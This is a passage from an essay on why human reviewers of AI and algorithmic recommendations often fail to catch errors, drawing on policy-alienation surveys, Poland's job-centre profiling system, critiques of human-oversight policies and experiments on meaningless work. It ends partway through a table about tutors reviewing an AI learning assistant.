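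Tummers concluded that professionals care more about seeing the logic of a policy than about having helped to shape it. This may be premature, because strategic powerlessness had a coefficient of −0.20 when it was the only dimension in the model, and the coefficient shrank as he added the others. Having a say may matter little, or it may matter indirectly, because people who had no say are quicker to find a policy pointless. In the second case, the effect would show up under meaninglessness instead. A single survey can't separate these explanations, and Tummers accepts that indirect effects are possible. The two near-zero coefficients therefore don't prove that an organisation would waste its time by consulting its reviewers.

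The two kinds of meaninglessness are strongly correlated (0.67), so the gap between −0.39 and −0.16 is also less informative than it looks. Adding client meaninglessness to a model that already included the other four raised the share of differences it explained by only about one percentage point. It is also unsurprising that people don't want to make time for a reform they expect to fail.

### Work alienation, boredom and disagreement

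*The effects of work alienation and policy alienation on behavior* (Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes policy alienation from work alienation, which is disconnection from one's job as a whole. In its example, a psychologist may be very happy in her work and feel alienated only from a new policy that threatens her patients' privacy. Tummers and colleagues tested the distinction in a survey of 790 Dutch midwives, whom they count as public employees because the state regulates and subsidises midwifery. The policy was a routine ultrasound scan at around 20 weeks of pregnancy. If the scan reveals certain defects, the midwife refers the woman to a gynaecologist and often has little more to do with the birth.

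Work alienation and policy alienation were almost unrelated, with no correlation between their measures above 0.09. Midwives who found their work as a whole meaningless reported less effort (a coefficient of −0.27) and more intention to leave (0.19). Those who felt powerless at work showed the same pattern more weakly (−0.12 and 0.14). Neither feeling was related to how they treated the ultrasound policy. Midwives who found the policy itself meaningless were less willing to implement it (−0.26) and supported it less (−0.37). The coefficients for policy powerlessness were −0.16 and −0.11. Policy alienation had no significant link to intention to leave and only a slight one to effort (−0.07 for policy meaninglessness).

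These effects are modest. The model explained between 8% and 19% of the differences among midwives, depending on the outcome. The study's measure of behavioural support was also a self-report, in which each midwife chose a number from 0 (active resistance) to 100 (championing the policy). The average was 73, so most midwives were cooperating.

Tummers and colleagues had expected this division because attitudes predict behaviour best when the two are equally specific. They cite a 1974 study which found that people's willingness to take part in the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, depended far more on what they thought of the club than on their concern for the environment in general. By the same logic, a reviewer's opinion of AI in general should be a poor predictor of how carefully she reads a file.

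The midwife survey weakens the case that policy alienation explains poor scrutiny, because scrutiny takes effort, and effort was related mainly to work alienation. But the ultrasound policy was only one part of the midwives' varied job, while the benefits reviewer spends all day checking recommendations. If she finds the checking pointless, she has little else at work to value, so her policy alienation and work alienation may be hard to tell apart. A doctor who checks a few AI-read scans between appointments is more like the midwives.

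Boredom is also distinct from policy alienation. It comes from monotony, which none of the 23 statements covers. The benefits reviewer may be bored after seventy files that needed no correction, even though her overrides stand and she knows that the next override could save someone's rent. Mackworth's participants lost vigilance even though they had no policy to feel alienated from.

Disagreement with a policy is harder to separate from alienation. In principle, someone can oppose a policy, lose the argument and still have the influence and freedom to apply it sensibly. Someone can also share a policy's aims but feel alienated because it doesn't seem to achieve them. This was apparently true of many of the mental healthcare professionals. Tummers found that they were unwilling to implement the reform because they doubted it would deliver efficiency or transparency, not because they opposed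 those goals as such.

The scale blurs this distinction because eight of its 23 statements are about whether the policy works. Someone who has calmly concluded from the evidence that it doesn't will score the same on those eight as someone who has given up in disgust. In AI review, the complaint may be true. If a supervisor restores every AI recommendation that a reviewer rejects, the reviewer's high score for powerlessness accurately describes her job, and trying to change how she feels would be a mistake.

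### The five dimensions for an AI reviewer

Applying the theory to AI oversight requires deciding what counts as the policy. In the table, the policy is the office's procedure for having a person review the system's recommendations.

| Dimension | The AI reviewer's position |
|---|---|
| Strategic powerlessness | She had no say in the rules for human review or in the choice of AI system |
| Tactical powerlessness | Managers set her quota, her screen and the steps for an override without asking her |
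| Operational powerlessness | She can't change the result of a file, or can't look beyond the data on the screen |
| Societal meaninglessness | She doubts that human review makes the office's decisions fairer or more accurate |
| Client meaninglessness | She doubts that her check does anything for the claimant whose file she is reading |

In the condition for checking a case, operational powerlessness lowers a, the chance that a correction will stand. Both kinds of meaninglessness lower v, the value of a correction to her. The Polish job-centre advisers whose managers forbade overrides would presumably have scored high on operational powerlessness. Strategic and tactical powerlessness don't appear in the condition, which fits their near-zero coefficients in the 2011 analysis. They may still matter indirectly, because the managers who ignore her advice also decide how many files she gets and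 how much paperwork an override involves.

### Willingness to implement and willingness to check

No published study appears to have used the policy alienation scale with people who oversee AI systems. The closest is a survey experiment by Wang, Xie and Li (2024). *Artificial intelligence, types of decisions, and street-level bureaucrats* compares how AI and human decision-making affected officials' perceived discretion, their sense of doing something meaningful for clients, and their willingness to implement. AI made officials feel they had less discretion but made them more willing to implement, whereas among the Dutch mental healthcare professionals, less discretion had gone with less willingness. When the decisions were routine, AI also increased officials' sense of doing something meaningful for clients. Perhaps the officials thought the AI was useful enough to make up for the lost discretion,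 or were glad to hand over some of the responsibility.

Someone can be willing to implement an AI system without being willing to check it. A reviewer who believes in the system and is happy to work with it would have a low alienation score if the survey statements were about the system. She might also be the quickest to approve its recommendations, much as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent less time on each application when they expected the tool to be accurate. An office that picked reviewers for their low scores could therefore end up with the staff who trust the system most.

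A reviewer may be alienated from the AI system, from the benefits policy behind it or from the task of reviewing, and each should affect her work differently. A reviewer who thinks the software is crude but believes that her checks protect claimants has good reason to read closely, while one who admires the software but thinks the office employs her only for show has almost none. A reviewer who objects to the benefit rules may override recommendations that apply them correctly. A researcher could ask about each kind of alienation by changing a few words in the templates. The Sierra Club result suggests that the answers about reviewing would predict scrutiny best, but this is a guess until someone compares the answers with the errors reviewers catch.

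Feeling powerless is also different from being powerless. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of research on human-centred workplaces, cites a study of AI-assisted manufacturing in which workers' perceived ability to influence decisions was the strongest predictor of their wellbeing and continued engagement with the AI tools. The review found no validated measure of how firms actually divide decisions between people and AI. Researchers can ask reviewers how much influence they think they have, but lack a standard way to compare the answers with the authority employers give those reviewers.

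The people in Tummers's surveys may not closely resemble AI reviewers. His definition covers professionals who regularly deal with clients in person, and 79% of the 478 mental healthcare respondents had postgraduate training. Such people expect to use their own judgement, and their professional associations expect ministers to consult them. A contractor who checks AI outputs and never meets the people affected may never have expected a say, and so may not miss having one. She may also find it harder to picture the claimant her work could help, which would make client meaninglessness a bigger problem for her than for a psychologist.

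Both surveys took place at a single point in time, so they can't establish what causes what. A reviewer might stop reading files because she finds the task meaningless, or she might have stopped because of her workload and now call the task meaningless because that is easier than admitting she neglects it. Experiments that vary how meaningful a task is can establish the direction of causation, though they usually involve simpler work than reviewing files.

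Some evidence suggests that alienated officials keep working hard. *Making the eyes of the state* (Cerna-Aragon and García, 2025) describes "algorithmic alienation" among street-level bureaucrats in Peru, who bent rules and found workarounds to make the system suit local conditions. In the Dutch disability study, many physicians and labour experts objected to the decree because they wanted to treat claimants properly, and they didn't seem to re-examine people any less rigorously. However, that impression is based on interviews and documents. Neither the interviews nor the later surveys compared professionals' decisions with the right answers, so they can't show whether alienated officials still catch errors or only appear to.

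## Powerlessness: seeing an error but not changing the result

Suppose the benefits reviewer spots the misplaced comma. She knows the claimant has done nothing wrong, but she approves the recommendation to stop the benefit. The office's records look the same as if she had never opened the file. But more training or a longer break wouldn't have helped this claimant, because the reviewer saw the error and expected that objecting would achieve nothing, or that the consequences for her would be too serious.

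### How powerlessness enters an oversight role

Strategic powerlessness starts when someone else chooses the system and sets the rules for reviewing it. A reviewer with no influence over those choices can correct a file but not the fault that caused the error. Suppose the system mishandles blank address fields in one of every 250 files, and she reviews 25,000 files a year, so 100 claimants are treated wrongly. If her first report leads the supplier to repair the fault within a month, that one check protects about 90 people. If nobody with influence over the software reads her reports, the same check protects one person, and she'll probably see the same error again later that week. Strategic powerlessness can therefore lower v, the value to her of a correction, in the condition for checking a case.

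Experts can be powerless too. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Tactical powerlessness concerns how a reviewer's own organisation sets up the review. According to AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project covering eight countries, welfare agencies rarely involve caseworkers in designing or introducing automated systems, although the systems often change caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities. The managers who set a reviewer's quota may never have closed a file, so they may not know, for example, that the override form takes 20 minutes, and that a reviewer with four and a half minutes per file falls four or five files behind each time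 she fills one in. Asking her might take an afternoon and could reduce k, the personal burden of overriding, for every reviewer in the office.

Operational powerlessness affects the file she is reviewing. She often has a formal right to override, but using it may achieve nothing, which lowers a (the chance that a correction stands). It may also burden her too much, which raises k.

She first decides whether to check a file, which the condition describes. If she finds an error, she then decides whether to override. She has already spent the effort of checking, so overriding is worthwhile if a × v > k. The table shows the heaviest burden she would accept in each decision, using the earlier values of p = 0.03, d = 0.6, v = 200 minutes and c = 3 minutes.

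| Chance that a correction stands | She checks files if an override costs less than | She corrects an error she has seen if an override costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33 minutes | 200 minutes |
| 90% | 13 minutes | 180 minutes |
| 50% | Never worth checking | 100 minutes |
| 10% | Never worth checking | 20 minutes |

The limit for checking is always lower, by c divided by p × d, or 167 minutes here. As overriding gets harder, a reviewer who weighs her options this way stops looking for errors long before she stops correcting the ones she happens to notice. That order seems plausible outside the example too. If so, an organisation that asks its reviewers whether they have ever approved something they knew was wrong will underestimate the damage, because most of the missed errors will be ones that nobody looked for.

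The EDPS notes that, besides the paperwork, people may hold back from overriding because they fear the consequences if the recommendation later proves correct. A reviewer whose override goes wrong has only her own judgement to point to, whereas she could have pointed to the system after a bad approval. *Between the Algorithm’s Recommendation and the Individual’s Will* makes the related point that institutions can make it harder to depart from a machine's recommendation by changing who has to justify what.

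### The Polish profiling system

From 2014 to 2019, counsellors in Poland's job centres had a formal right to override software that sorted every registered unemployed person into one of three "profiles of assistance", but using that right was burdensome. Money for training and job subsidies was scarce, and the labour ministry, which had introduced the software, wanted more control over how job centres shared it out. The ministry promoted the software as objective, in contrast to counsellors' subjective assessments.

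The software was a simple points system, not AI in the current sense, but it put counsellors in the same position as people who review AI output. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes a questionnaire of 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers, such as age, education and time out of work, from existing records. The counsellor asked the other questions in an interview and ticked the closest listed answer to each. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, which the software used to calculate the person's "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness". Together, these determined the profile.

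Profile I was for people who supposedly needed little help. Profile II gave access to the widest range of support. People in profile III had almost nothing to apply for, because the regular programmes excluded them and job centres rarely ran the optional ones. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

Unemployed people could not appeal against their profile, and counsellors had instructions to hide the list of answers from them. Those who refused profiling lost their unemployed status (Scott, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The counsellor was therefore the only safeguard in the job centre against a wrong profile.

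In a 2015 letter to job centre directors, the ministry reported that counsellors had changed 0.58% of profiles, or about one in 170. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one profile, so at least that many knew they could. In later figures, the share of changed profiles was below 4%, which suggests that overrides became more common but remained rare.

Counsellors could accept a profile without explanation. To change one, they had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. In its handbook, the ministry told counsellors that they could change a profile if a person's attitude didn't match his answers. This guidance encouraged them to look for people who were misleading the software, rather than for cases where the software had profiled someone wrongly.

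Counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and one short-staffed office profiled 60 to 70 people a day. By December that year, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska calculate that this left at most 15 seconds per question, and they suspect that counsellors skipped some questions. Typing a justification could easily have taken as long as the interview.

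There were almost certainly errors to catch. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the tool failed basic methodological standards. Its data on unemployed people were unreliable, and its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analyses. These flaws don't show how many individual profiles were wrong, so we can't use the override rate to work out what share of errors was missed. But it is hard to believe that such a tool was right more than 99% of the time.

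Even an override that stood might make little difference. Moving someone from profile III to profile II allowed her to apply for support, but there were far too few places. Job centres with better results received extra money that they could pay out as staff bonuses, so counsellors had a reason to favour people who were likely to find work anyway, which one senior manager called "picking raisins".

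Other institutions eventually stopped the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog, obtained the scoring rules after a court ruled in 2016 that they were public information. The Ombudsman took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which found in 2018 that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, should have specified the data the tool used. The government withdrew profiling the following year. The counsellors' overrides could correct individual profiles but did not change the formula.

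### Why critical counsellors rarely said no

Many counsellors disliked the algorithm but seldom overrode it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why. They concluded that the reluctance depended on context, including policy and organisation, and that some counsellors worked around the software without openly correcting it. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, uses the Polish case to build a broader framework of four groups of factors that shape oversight by front-line staff, relating to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Earlier research had focused on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on automated systems.

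The law named the three profiles but didn't explain how to assign people to them, and the ministry kept the scoring rules secret until 2016. A counsellor who thought a profile was wrong therefore had no clear standard to cite in her justification, even though she knew the ministry might read it.

In practice, local managers decided how far staff could use their right to override. According to the EDPS, some managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. These managers were somewhat powerless themselves, and they passed that powerlessness on to their staff, who could use their formal right only by defying their supervisor.

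Professionalism covers what counsellors thought their job was. Niklas reports that many treated the computer as the decision-maker, while others used profiling as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. Some didn't want to change the results. One counsellor considered profile III "a big plus" because she didn't have to look after the people in it and had more time for those she could help, so an easier override would probably not have changed what she did.

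Counsellors had no way to record some disagreements in the software. One question, about what made it difficult for the person to find work, had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record weren't among them. For a homeless person, a counsellor might tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Because counsellors entered the answers, they could also influence a profile before the software calculated it, which left no override in the records. The ministry's 0.58% therefore understates how often counsellors affected the outcome.

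These factors fit operational powerlessness but don't isolate it. A counsellor might leave a profile alone because her manager had forbidden changes, because she had already steered the answers, because the profile suited her or because she thought it was right. The four groups don't show how much each reason mattered. Comparing offices where managers banned overrides with similar offices where they didn't would come closer to showing this, especially if someone independently reassessed a sample of the profiles. The Polish research does show that counsellors could be critical of a system and still hardly ever override it.

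### The moral crumple zone

Reviewers who can't change the result add little to the quality of decisions. Organisations may employ them anyway because the law rewards having a human in the process. Reviewers may also be useful as people to blame, even if nobody planned it that way. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system, because the human operator takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over.

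Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup supply didn't work because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators had to judge the water level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

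Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, including a control room that gave operators poor information, but it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. Elish doesn't dispute that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that the public story centred on the people in the control room even though managers had let the pipe problem continue for weeks and had told workers to cut corners on valve tests.

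The example shows a lack of accurate information more than a lack of power. The operators had the authority to override an automatic safety system, and they did so when it was doing the right thing. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver could have braked, but according to investigators she was watching a television show on her phone. They also faulted Uber's system for failing to guard against such distraction. A person can thus end up in a moral crumple zone because she couldn't act, didn't know enough or had a job in which her attention was bound to lapse.

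Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate the concept, so her cases don't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. The prospect of blame might make reviewers more careful, or it might just make them more inclined to approve. The latter seems more likely in Poland, because the software's warning applied only to profiles that counsellors changed.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

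Moral crumple zones explain who takes the blame after a failure. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that oversight policies help create the failures as well. His argument has four steps:

1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. People can't reliably do the kind of oversight these policies describe.
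3. The condition therefore makes flawed algorithms seem safe without making them safe.
4. When an algorithm causes harm, agency leaders and suppliers can blame the person who was supposed to prevent it.

The first step comes from Green's review of 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, and all of these are passed or proposed laws. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Ten of those concern controversial American tools that estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend or that a child is being neglected or abused. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely. Green searched for texts that discuss human oversight, so his review shows how policies describe it, not how many policies depend on it.

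For the second step, he draws on research on automation bias and on experiments in which people struggled to tell good algorithmic predictions from bad ones, often following the bad and rejecting the good. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer didn't reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong answers more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

His evidence on American judges is the most relevant to powerlessness, because judges are free to override a risk score. They often do, mostly to detain people whose scores supported release. Several studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. It is hard to prove that a given detention was a mistake, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. But the racial gap is hard to defend, and a lack of authority can't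 explain it.

More recent research supports Green. In a large study, Gaudeul and other European Commission researchers found that a discriminatory AI influenced overseers to discriminate, and that overseers also overrode a fair AI to suit their own discriminatory preferences. According to the EDPS, the research included experiments with 1,400 professionals, who were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Giving such reviewers more power may only increase the effect of their biases on decisions.

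The questionnaire had no answer for homelessness, so the software couldn't record it. When some of the Polish counsellors noticed that a person was homeless, they made sure that person ended up in profile III, the group with almost no support, whatever the software calculated.

Green's main example for the third step is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the tool but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a tool that isn't allowed to change any sentences can't improve them. He gives a similar example from Austria, where the public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and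 precise but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. Koulu, in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, likewise warns that human oversight could become "an empty procedural shell" that serves to justify automation.

This step has the weakest support. In Green's examples, courts and agencies defend algorithms by pointing to human discretion, but the examples don't show that they would have abandoned the algorithms without it. The Polish ministry, by contrast, defended profiling mainly by claiming that the software was more objective than its staff, so it might well have introduced the tool even if staff couldn't override it.

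For the final step, Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and a detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could and should have investigated further, but they hadn't chosen to use such an inaccurate system. Green thinks oversight policies would weaken accountability in this way even if reviewers were good at catching errors, because the policies direct attention to the individual decision and away from the people who bought the system.

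### Institutional oversight and the case for better roles

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in which an agency must pass two stages before it uses an algorithm for important decisions. First, it must justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. If it plans to rely on reviewers, it must also present evidence that they can do what it expects of them. Second, it must publish the justification, and it may use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Green doesn't want governments to ban all their algorithms, or to remove the reviewers and let algorithms decide alone.

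Under this scheme, the benefits office would have to show in advance that its reviewers can catch wrong recommendations in four and a half minutes per file. The Polish ministry would have had to defend its formula before any counsellor used it, and its methodological faults might have come out years earlier. The proposal gives the public more power over the choice of system, but it doesn't necessarily give reviewers any. It could also become a formality if busy agencies learn to write convincing justifications.

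The main reply to Green is that the failures he describes come partly from badly designed roles. The EDPS accepts much of his diagnosis but thinks organisations can do a lot about it. It says they should make sure that nobody suffers for overriding a system, and when something goes wrong, they should look for causes in the alerts, procedures and workload before blaming the person on duty. The Polish case can't settle the matter, because the counsellors there worked under almost none of these conditions. Their low override rate is evidence only against the role they were given.

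There is also some evidence that people with discretion can catch errors. Green mentions an evaluation of the child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Because of a technical fault, the tool sometimes showed call workers the wrong risk score. The workers were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them which scores were wrong. The evidence comes from one tool in one county, but the errors were real and the staff were doing their normal work.

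Green calls the limits of human oversight an open empirical question and suggests further research on measures such as asking people for their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. He also suggests testing rules that require officials to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Similar burdens probably discouraged good overrides in Poland, but they might be useful where officials often override for bad reasons, as the judges seem to have done. An organisation that makes overriding harder should therefore find out which overrides officials stop making.

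He remains sceptical because governments usually adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. This objection is strong when the reviewer has only the data the algorithm used, but weaker when she can telephone the claimant or read a document the algorithm didn't have. She can notice a misplaced comma without being better at predicting fraud, but she needs the authority to correct the amount.

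## Meaninglessness: not seeing what the review achieves

Suppose the benefits reviewer stops a wrong recommendation, and this time no supervisor reverses her. The claimant keeps his benefit and pays his rent. She never finds out, because the file disappears when she clicks "override" and the next one opens. She had the power to correct the error and used it, but she sees only what she would have seen if the office had discarded her correction.

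### Pointless, hidden or dull

A reviewer might call her job meaningless in any of three situations, and each needs a different remedy. The job is pointless if it changes nothing, for example because a supervisor restores every recommendation she rejects. Its effect is hidden if her corrections stand but nobody tells her what became of them. The job is merely dull if she knows whom her corrections help but has to read 97 files without errors to find the three that need correcting.

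Tummers's scale measures perceptions, so a reviewer whose work has no effect can get the same scores as one who can't see the effect of hers. Either may doubt that her check does anything for the claimant (client meaninglessness) and that human review improves the office's decisions (societal meaninglessness). She can also have one doubt without the other. If a claimant writes to thank her, she'll know that one override mattered, but she may still suspect that the office employs reviewers to make a poor system look respectable. Neither kind of meaninglessness includes finding the work dull. The scale also doesn't detect pointless work when a reviewer is unaware that her supervisor reverses her decisions. She may score low on both kinds of meaninglessness and read every file carefully, even though her reviews have no effect.

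In the condition for checking a case, a pointless task means that a, the chance that a correction stands, is close to zero. A hidden effect does not change a, but it may lower the reviewer's estimate of a and also lower v, the value she places on a correction. Dullness makes each check take more effort and gradually lowers her chance of noticing an error. More authority would help when the task is pointless, information when its effect is hidden, and variety or rest when it is dull. Telling her moving stories about claimants when her overrides never stand would mislead her.

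The effects of review are unusually likely to be hidden. Even if the reviewer works perfectly, she changes the outcome of only three files in 100, and the best result for the other 97 is that nothing happens. She doesn't see her failures either, because a wrong recommendation she approves looks like any other approval.

### What people do when their work is thrown away

Several experiments have kept a task and its pay the same while changing what people believed about its use. In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) count work as meaningful if someone acknowledges it or if it has some purpose, however small. They paid 104 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find ten pairs of adjacent s's on a sheet of random letters. The first sheet paid 55 cents, each sheet after that paid five cents less than the one before, and students could stop whenever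 they chose.

The experimenter looked over and filed each sheet that one group of students finished, and they completed 9.0 sheets on average. He put a second group's sheets on a pile without looking, and they completed 6.8. He put a third group's sheets straight into a shredder, and they completed 6.3. The difference between the last two groups could be chance, so ignoring people's work discouraged them about as much as destroying it. A reviewer whose error reports go into an unread inbox may react much as if her manager had deleted them.

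In their second experiment, 40 male Harvard students built Lego figures, again for a falling rate of pay. Students built an average of 10.6 figures when the finished ones stayed on the desk, but 7.2 when the experimenter took each one apart while they built the next. Faster builders made more figures when the figures stayed intact (a correlation of 0.84), but speed had no clear relationship with output when they were dismantled (0.25). If reviewing works the same way, an office that hires very capable people for a pointless role will gain little from their ability.

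Both experiments measured how much people did before they quit, but the benefits reviewer can't stop partway through her files. She can only reduce her effort by putting less into each file, so the effect on quality matters more for her. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) measured quality separately from quantity.

Chandler and Kapelner hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, without telling them it was an experiment. Each worker had to click on the centre of every cell in a medical image. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. Workers earned ten cents for the first image, and the rate fell to two cents as they went on. One group was told that they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers. A second group was told only to mark "objects of interest".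 A third group got the same instructions as the second, but was also told that nobody would keep their labels.

| | Labels discarded | No purpose given | Helping cancer researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 72% | 76% | 81% |
| Labelled five or more images | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 61% | 65% | 68% |
| Average rating of the task's meaning (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

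The accuracy figures in the table count each worker once. When Chandler and Kapelner counted every image and adjusted for country, discarding the labels lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. Telling workers they were helping cancer researchers raised it by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. But it raised the share of workers who labelled five or more images by 8.5 points, while discarding the labels made no clear difference to that share.

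People who knew that their labels would be thrown away did about as much work but did it less carefully. An employer should worry about this in its reviewers, because a manager who counts closed files would not notice the drop in care. The result for the cancer story is also discouraging, because it suggests that reminding reviewers how much claimants depend on them might lead them to close more files but not to examine them more carefully.

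However, the drop in accuracy may not have much to do with meaning. Workers whose labels would be discarded also knew that nobody would check them, which Chandler and Kapelner suggest as a reason for their carelessness. These workers also didn't rate the task as significantly less meaningful than the group with no stated purpose did, although only people who finished answered that question. Much of the drop was in precision, since they still clicked within five pixels of 88% of the cells on average, against 90% in the group with no stated purpose.

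Repetition seems to have affected accuracy more than either message did. After their first ten images, workers were about 14 percentage points less accurate, roughly twice the loss from being told their labels would be discarded. People can find a task dull even when it is meaningful, though some of the drop may reflect which workers kept going, since people who label dozens of images for two cents each are probably working fast.

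Another experiment comes closer to separating lost purpose from lack of checking. In *When the Meaning of Work Has Disappeared*, Chadi, Jeworrek and Mertins (2017) used a real project that was unexpectedly cancelled after people had finished their work. As the German economic research institute IWH describes in *Meaningless Work Threatens Employees’ Job Performance*, the workers had completed an inventory for an archive, and a week later the researchers invited them to an online survey for a fixed payment. They reminded one group that the inventory had been meaningful. They told another that the archive had since been dissolved, and a third that the inventory had lost its original purpose but would still be useful for research.

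People who learned that their earlier work on the inventory had been for nothing put much less effort into the survey, and the alternative purpose seemed to make up for the loss. The survey itself had not become pointless, so the disappointment carried over into new work. If that also happens in offices, a reviewer who finds out in March that nobody read her January error reports may read April's files less carefully, even if her manager has started reading the reports by then.

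### Meeting the person who benefits

*Impact and the art of motivation maintenance* (Grant, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in showing workers a benefit of their work that they didn't normally see. It studied 39 paid callers who telephoned a university's former students to ask for donations. Some of the money paid for scholarships, but the callers did not normally meet the students who received them. Seventeen callers spent ten minutes reading a letter from a scholarship student and then asking him questions. Twelve read the same letter and discussed it among themselves, and ten neither read the letter nor met the student.

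A month later, callers who had met the student averaged 261 minutes on the phone in a week and raised $503, up from 108 minutes and $186 before the meeting. Callers who had only read the letter barely changed, from 143 to 147 minutes and from $252 to $254. The remaining callers' phone time rose from 120 to 179 minutes, which could be due to chance.

A ten-minute chat seems unlikely to almost triple someone's results in most cases. The groups were tiny, and who met the student depended partly on which shifts he could attend. The callers who met him had also started with the lowest averages, though the groups didn't differ significantly at that point.

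Two laboratory experiments in the same article help explain when contact works. In the first, students edited job application letters for Eric, who was actually working with the researchers. Students who had made small talk with him beforehand spent 31 minutes on the letters, compared with 24 minutes for those who hadn't. In the second, Eric said nothing to the students, and some never saw him. A form told half of them that he needed a job to pay his rent and stay at university, and the other half that he wanted extra spending money. Students who had seen him and read that he needed rent money spent an average of 30.5 minutes editing, compared with 25.8 to 27.0 minutes in the other three groups.

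Reading that the work mattered was not enough, and neither was seeing Eric when little was at stake. Contact seems to help when a task has an important effect that the worker would otherwise find hard to picture. It probably won't help a reviewer whose supervisor reverses all her overrides, and meeting a claimant she can't protect may even make the job harder to bear.

Grant and colleagues measured how long students spent editing, but not the quality of their edits. More time would help a reviewer who stops reading early. But caring more about claimants may just lower her threshold for objecting, so that she catches more errors and also holds up more sound recommendations.

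The evidence from other workplaces is mixed. In *The significance of task significance* (2008), Grant reported that emphasizing a job's importance again raised fundraising callers' performance and made lifeguards more dedicated and helpful. But *A field experiment on the impact of beneficiary contact on federal employee perceptions* (2021) points out that research on contact with beneficiaries had mostly studied undergraduates, call-centre workers and volunteers, whose motives may differ from those of government staff.

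Gentler reminders have worked less well with real officials. Vogel and Willems (2022), in *The Effects of Making Public Service Employees Aware of Their Prosocial and Societal Impact*, studied a short exercise that made public employees think about the good their work does. In Hansen's (2022) replication with 412 public servants, the effects appeared smaller than in the original study, and a database of replications lists the attempt as failed. Nobody appears to have published a direct independent replication of the Lego experiment. Chandler and Kapelner's study comes closest, and its results on quantity were broadly similar.

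### Eight tutors and an AI learning assistant

None of these experiments involved checking an AI system. Faas and colleagues spent three months following tutors who did this in a university statistics course. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with their weekly exercises, producing 2,493 interactions. Besides teaching and marking, each of the eight tutors had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

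The tutors had plenty of freedom in how they reviewed and found the workload manageable. Their main complaints were about repetition, isolation and not knowing whether their feedback made a difference. They called the work "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". Seven of the eight raised the unclear effect of their feedback in the first workshop, and all eight did in the second. One said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors also brought up the task less and less in their weekly meetings, which may have been an early sign of disengagement.

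Some parts of the work did feel worthwhile. One tutor called catching the assistant misbehaving "a dopamine hit", and others enjoyed learning from its conversations. Faas and colleagues warn that a tutor who learns from the assistant may gradually lose the independent judgement she needs to assess it.

In week nine, the researchers made six changes to the tutors' software. One of them altered the assistant itself.

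| Change | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by criteria such as length | Among the most valued changes. Tutors could pick more stimulating conversations but still found the work repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation with a comment for other tutors | Created "a sense of community". Tutors had already been sharing conversations privately |
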